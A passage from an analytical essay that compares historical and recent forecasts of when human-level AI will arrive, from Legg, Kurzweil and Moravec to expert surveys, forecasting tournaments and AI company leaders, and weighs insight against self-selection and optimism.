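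He also told Kruel that he would see it as a warning sign that human-level AI was getting close if a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer what it learned from one game to another. DeepMind's best-known Atari system, published in 2015, learned 49 games from the screen image, but it trained on each game separately, so it met only the first part of this condition.

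### Where Legg's date came from

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first made the prediction more than two decades earlier. He was a software engineer at the time and had just read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took the idea seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he started a doctorate in AI. This looks like self-selection, because he predicted an early date before he began his research career. But Legg also worked for Ben Goertzel at some point and may have had contact with AGI research before he read the book.

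DeepMind's interests cannot explain Legg's date, because he published it the year before he co-founded the company and had already held it for about a decade.

Kurzweil's own date came from the falling price of computing. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he describes a curve on which the computation a dollar buys grew about 75 quadrillion-fold between a 1939 machine and a modern Nvidia chip. In 1999 he used the curve to predict human-level intelligence in computers by 2029, a deadline that has also not yet passed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he makes the narrower claim that computers will pass the Turing test in 2029.

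Legg later gained technical knowledge that few others had. By 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher in London, learning neuroscience. He pointed out that the brain appears to use temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction of future reward using the prediction it makes a moment later. He took this as a strong hint that reinforcement learning belonged in an AGI, although many people had told him it was irrelevant. The hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He guessed that within ten years, work on deep networks and related models would produce something powerful enough to fill its role.

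Those judgements have held up well. Large language models, which learn to predict sequences of text, became impressive around 2019 and 2020, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve them. But Legg's date did not come from this technical foresight. He had adopted the date ten years before he wrote down these judgements, and what he learned in between did not change it.

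Perhaps Legg's later research confirmed a date he first took from Kurzweil. If so, others with the same knowledge should have reached similar dates. In 2009 Legg recommended Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's papers on deep networks, a line of research that later succeeded. Hinton and Bengio knew that work as well as anyone, but according to Legg both thought his forecast was "pretty crazy". They changed their minds only in 2023, when they began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years.

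In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), the blogger Al Fin argued that forecasts of 2020 or 2025 were likely to be wrong because human intelligence is not algorithmic, so AGI researchers would have no working template to copy. The 2025 forecast was indeed too early, but his reasoning looks much weaker now that AI has advanced considerably with algorithms and without closely copying the brain.

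### Moravec and the computing-power method

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had used a similar method a decade before Kurzweil. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* explains that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* plotted the growth of computing power and compared it with an estimate of the brain's power. Moravec calculated how much computing would match the retina, whose function scientists understood fairly well, and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10 teraops, or ten trillion operations per second. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

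The book's date for human-level robots was about 2028. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that Moravec had said forty years in 1988 and was still saying so a decade later, and asked whether robots would be like fusion power, always thirty years away. Moravec replied "Patience" and said that fusion now seemed only ten years off. The headline of *Superhumanism*, a profile held by Elon University, gives his date as 2040.

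In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized this kind of forecast, using Moravec as an example. He argued that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition grows, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can extrapolate the first from a graph but doesn't know the other two, and lacking any one of the three makes the predicted date unreliable.

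Yudkowsky said Moravec had predicted that strong AI would arrive in 2010. Several people replied that this was a misreading, because the book gave 2010 as the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer and 2028 for human-level AI. One response to them was that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after ten more years had passed. The critics were right about the date, and the 1998 interviewer had read the book the same way. The wrong date still spread, and *Hans Moravec*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists it as appearing there in February 2022.

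Later progress supports part of each side's case. Hardware improved faster than Moravec expected. Legg noted in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10^13 calculations per second. This matched Moravec's 10 teraops about twenty years before he expected a personal computer to reach it. But nobody had human-level AI to run on it, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky described.

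Moravec's estimate also covers only the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. A 10-teraops machine would need around a thousand years to do that, and GPT-3 was well short of human level.

Moravec's supporters can point out that AI took off once researchers applied far more computing power to fairly simple learning methods. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has long argued that scale drives AI progress, writes of Moravec's "vindication" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026). That is fair with regard to the importance of computing power, but it doesn't show that Moravec's method can produce a reliable date. If AGI does arrive around 2028, his original forecast will have been right partly because he underestimated both how fast computing power would grow and how much of it AGI would need, and the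 two errors cancelled out.

The dates forecast by Moravec (2028), Kurzweil (2029) and Legg (2028) are close, but they provide little independent confirmation of each other. Legg started from Kurzweil's book, and Kurzweil and Moravec both extrapolated the price of computing.

### Schmidhuber's 2040

Jürgen Schmidhuber led research at the Swiss institute where Legg did his doctorate, and his early work on neural networks contributed to modern deep learning. From 2006 he wrote about an apparent historical pattern in which the gaps between the most important events keep halving and shrink to nothing around 2040. He linked this to the arrival of machines that rival human brains. He also warned that the pattern might come from how people remember the past, since recent events take up more room in memory than distant ones.

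Schmidhuber's forecast can't be scored until about 2040, though it would look late if AGI arrived by 2030. It is also weak evidence for insight of any kind, because he based the date on a list of historical events rather than on his extensive knowledge of neural networks.

### The hindsight problem

One LessWrong commenter praised Legg for carrying out many of the ambitious goals he had written down before DeepMind existed. That record is impressive, but someone can be good at building AI without being good at forecasting it. Another commenter, whose own median for human-level AI was near the end of the century, pointed out that several of Moravec's hardware-based predictions had already failed. This commenter said they would give much more weight to people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

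The larger problem is that people single out early forecasters after seeing how things turned out. With enough forecasts, some will be close to the truth whatever happens. If 23 researchers spread their dates evenly over fifty years, for example, one of them will come within about a year of any date in that range. The optimists of 1956–1973 were just as confident as Legg and were wrong, and if AI had stalled in 2015, Legg would probably be counted among them. A fair test has to start with forecasters chosen before anyone knew the outcome, including those now forgotten.

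### Kruel's interviewees as a fixed group

Kruel emailed experts in 2011 and 2012, partly to learn what they thought about the risks of AI and partly to make them aware of those risks. He chose whom to contact, starting with Marvin Minsky, who never replied. Others included researchers in reinforcement learning and the team behind IBM's Watson. The sample was not random, but he chose it long before the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviewees, 20 of whom gave full numerical answers. The median years for human-level AI were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

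The table shows six of the people who gave all three years, grouped by their main line of work. Hall and Rohrer are borderline cases.

| Interviewee | Work | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AGI | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Pei Wang | AGI | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| J. Storrs Hall | AGI, independent scientist | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Nils Nilsson | Mainstream AI | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
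| Brandon Rohrer | Robotics | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Tim Finin | Mainstream AI | about 2032 | about 2112 | about 2212 |

Kruel asked Wang and Hall about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, but asked the others about "human-level" machine intelligence. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, used his own definition instead, under which machines would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

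None of the six forecasts has failed, because none of the 50% years has passed. The 10% years of the three AGI researchers have passed without AGI, but that should happen to a well-calibrated forecaster nine times out of ten. If progress stalls, Hall's forecast will be the first to look seriously wrong, since he gave only a 10% chance to a date after 2040.

If Metaculus forecasters are right to expect general AI around 2030, the three mainstream forecasts look too late and the AGI researchers look more accurate for now. Nilsson, Rohrer and Finin each gave general AI by then a chance of 10% or less. Nilsson's forecast of 2050 is the easiest of the three to defend, because many human jobs involve physical work, which robots may take longer to master.

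The interviews also show selection into forecasting, meaning that people who expect AGI soon are more willing to give a date. Kruel's interview with Legg and three of his group rounds included 13 named people. All three AGI researchers gave years, but only three of the ten others did. If willingness to answer had nothing to do with field, there would be about a 7% chance that all three AGI researchers were among the six who answered.

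Respondents who gave no years were mostly sceptical. David Plaisted said that human-level intelligence always comes later than people think. Pat Hayes rejected the idea of a "human level" and thought that nobody would ever build an accurate copy of a human mind. The median of the numerical answers excludes such people, so it is too early to represent what the whole group believed.

Legg wrote in 2009 that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and kept AGI out of their papers because they feared colleagues would take them for cranks. The researchers who published dates may therefore not have been typical of the field.

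AI Impacts classed 10 of the interviewees with usable forecasts as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. Its comparison of public predictions since 2000 included only 29 from those two groups. If it used the same classification there, about four fifths of those 29 predictions came from people whom one blogger chose to email.

The sceptics who declined to give dates still made claims that can be checked against what happened. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, wished that the field were on track to create something as clever as a frog. An expert who asked Kruel for anonymity said that none of the existing techniques seemed likely to lead to truly human-like intelligence, and that AI needed a breakthrough from someone comparable to Newton or Einstein. Legg was clearly better than these sceptics at predicting which methods would work. In 2009 he had already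 picked out two of the existing techniques, deep networks and reinforcement learning.

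## Forecasts checked against recent AI progress

AI has advanced enough since 2022 to test many earlier forecasts. The largest set comes from mainstream AI researchers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 2,778 responses to the 2023 survey.

The organisers of the 2023 survey tried to limit self-selection. They wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered $50 for a reply and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 15% replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, so the results may under-represent people who work on the most advanced systems.

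### How much the wording matters

Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which the survey defined as unaided machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
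|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(One table in the paper has 2138 instead of 2136.)

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation, unlike those asked about HLMI, first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Starting with the hardest cases may have made full automation seem further off.

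Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. This difference is about as large as the gap between conferences in 2018. If a change of wording can halve the forecast time, a gap of that size between two groups need not reflect much difference in knowledge.

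Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. A separate calculation gives their forecasts some support. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come since they joined it, and extrapolating from those estimates gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance in that area, fairly close to the 24 years they gave for HLMI.

Neither time in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to the dates researchers gave. If insight came with experience, veterans should have given different dates from newcomers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia, however, expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

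The paper does not compare HLMI dates by how much thought respondents had given to them, although the anonymised answers are public, so someone could check. It does compare estimates of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe this way. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. Discussing a similar comparison, Grace and colleagues note that thinking presumably improves predictions, but that worried people may also choose to think more. Any link between thought and early HLMI dates would be ambiguous for the same reason.

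### Milestones that came early or late

AI Impacts also asked about narrower milestones, many of which have now been reached. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts. By his count, six milestones arrived earlier than the 2016 respondents' median date and six later. The 2022 forecasts did much worse. All nine milestones reached by the time of grading had arrived earlier than forecast, eight of them outside the respondents' 90% range.

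Some of those errors concerned milestones that AI had already reached. The 2022 respondents didn't expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, but an AI called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander suggests that people partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later.

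The forecasts were also too early for some tasks and too late for others. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry by about 2021, but it still couldn't in 2023. They also expected AI to take until 2051 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest, and until 2066 to prove theorems worthy of top journals. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

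The most recent published survey, from 2024, was too early for respondents to anticipate this. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its results as "sooner than we thought". Yet Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. These are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The 2023 version of the survey question required AI to work without further human input, and some recent results may not meet that condition, but this can't explain most of a 28-year error.

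AI researchers as a whole underestimated progress in mathematics, so anyone who leaned towards early dates would have done better on these questions, whether they had insight or were simply optimistic. Selection cannot explain the underestimate, because losing a small minority to AGI research barely changes the average forecast of those who remain.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

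In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, while domain experts are recruited for their knowledge of a subject. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts.

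By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
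| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result would. If they had been independent, the whole set would have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

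Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The domain experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

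The experts may have been optimistic about technology in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Whether the hydrogen error supports this depends on who made each forecast. The institute compared accuracy using experts "on questions within their domain of expertise", but its summary does not list who qualified for each question. If it applied the same rule to the individual forecasts, climate specialists made the hydrogen forecasts and AI specialists made the AI ones. The hydrogen error would then not be evidence about the AI specialists' general optimism.

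Self-selection could also explain these results. In both fields, specialists expected their own technology to advance faster than generalists did, but only the AI specialists were closer to the truth. If people choose a field because they believe in it, specialists will tend to be optimistic in every field and will be more accurate only where the technology does well. The AI specialists may still have known something that the superforecasters didn't, but four closely related questions aren't enough to distinguish insight from optimism that happened to be right.

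A forecast about AGI itself is still unresolved. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% to the experts' 91%. Grace and colleagues count only 59 experts in AI, nuclear and biological risk combined, so a handful of people could have moved the AI specialists' median.

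### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute has surveyed a larger panel since June 2025. The panel's experts include computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), a much broader group than AGI researchers. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to the project's own report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whereas AI Impacts estimated that its 2023 survey took 16 minutes.

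The panel's experts no longer forecast AGI earlier than the superforecasters do. In the spring 2026 survey, AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

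Superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

Generalists caught up with the AI specialists' 2022 forecasts once the evidence became public. This is what we would expect if the specialists had seen something early, but good generalists would also have caught up if the specialists had merely been lucky. The comparison is also loose because the two projects used different experts and different questions about AGI.

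The panel's experts have also underestimated recent progress. On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the set of problems changes over time.

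Mathematics was again the biggest surprise. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the other groups gave similar odds. Experts disagreed widely about the chance by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

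AI has since helped to solve two of these problems. The Navier–Stokes solution that Todd describes came in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A mathematician guided the AI towards that proof, but the panel's question counted AI assistance. Formal resolution depends on the institute's own criteria. Either way, these results do little to show whether experts or superforecasters forecast better, because both groups thought such a solution unlikely.

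The panel's figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is its estimate of the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, not the chance of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed this out, and the institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

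Another survey comes closer to testing people who expect AGI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their median forecasts for 2025 were about right on most of the benchmarks related to AI research. This shows that people who expect HLMI early can also make good short-range forecasts. But almost everyone in the group expected it early, so the survey offers no comparison with people who expected it much later.

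### Company leaders

The companies that aim to build AGI now employ many of the people closest to the work, and the companies' leaders often predict when AGI will arrive. The table includes forecasts from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
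| Altman | AI agents join the workforce | January 2025 | 2025 | Graded as missed |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis | DeepMind and mathematicians solve a Millennium Prize problem | January 2025 | Mid-2026 | Missed, but OpenAI solved the same problem in September 2026 |
| Amodei | AGI | 2025 | 2026–2027 | Open |
| Musk | AGI | 2025 | 2029 | Open |

The first three verdicts come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The verdict on Altman's forecast is the most debatable, because he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce and did not say how many would have to do so for the forecast to be correct. The two AGI dates come from *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which calls Musk's predictions "consistent", although he had earlier expected AI to surpass any human by 2025.

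All four expired forecasts were too early. But the Ledger by design collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be more extreme than what leaders usually say. In Todd's wider comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that progress leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

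The wait was up to three times as long as they said. If that ratio also held for AGI, which nobody can check yet, Amodei's date of 2026–2027 would become a range from 2026 to about 2031. By contrast, the AI authors surveyed in December 2024 overestimated the wait for a major mathematical result by a factor of more than 15, though that was one of their worst errors.

Forecasting early dates can help leaders of AI companies raise money, recruit staff and influence governments. Wladawsky-Berger quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". The planning fallacy would also push these leaders' forecasts earlier, since they are predicting their own companies' work.

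They also see results before anyone else. Hassabis said in January 2025 that his team was "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and expected to finish within a year and a half. Panelists who gave high odds of AI helping to solve such a problem often cited his statement, while those who gave low odds mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company produced the solution about two months after his deadline, but the panelists who took him seriously were still closer to the actual outcome.

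Outside forecasters still learn a good deal from evidence about what happens inside the companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were already known for forecasting early dates. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November 2026, they all moved their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Information like this gives insiders an advantage in forecasting at least the next year or two, but it is less clear how much it helps with more distant dates.

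Early expectations extend beyond the leaders who speak in public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Among the staff surveyed, 59% also said that AI cut the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Daily experience with AI may therefore explain some of the difference in expectations, but people who doubt that AI will soon matter much are also less likely to apply for a job at Anthropic.
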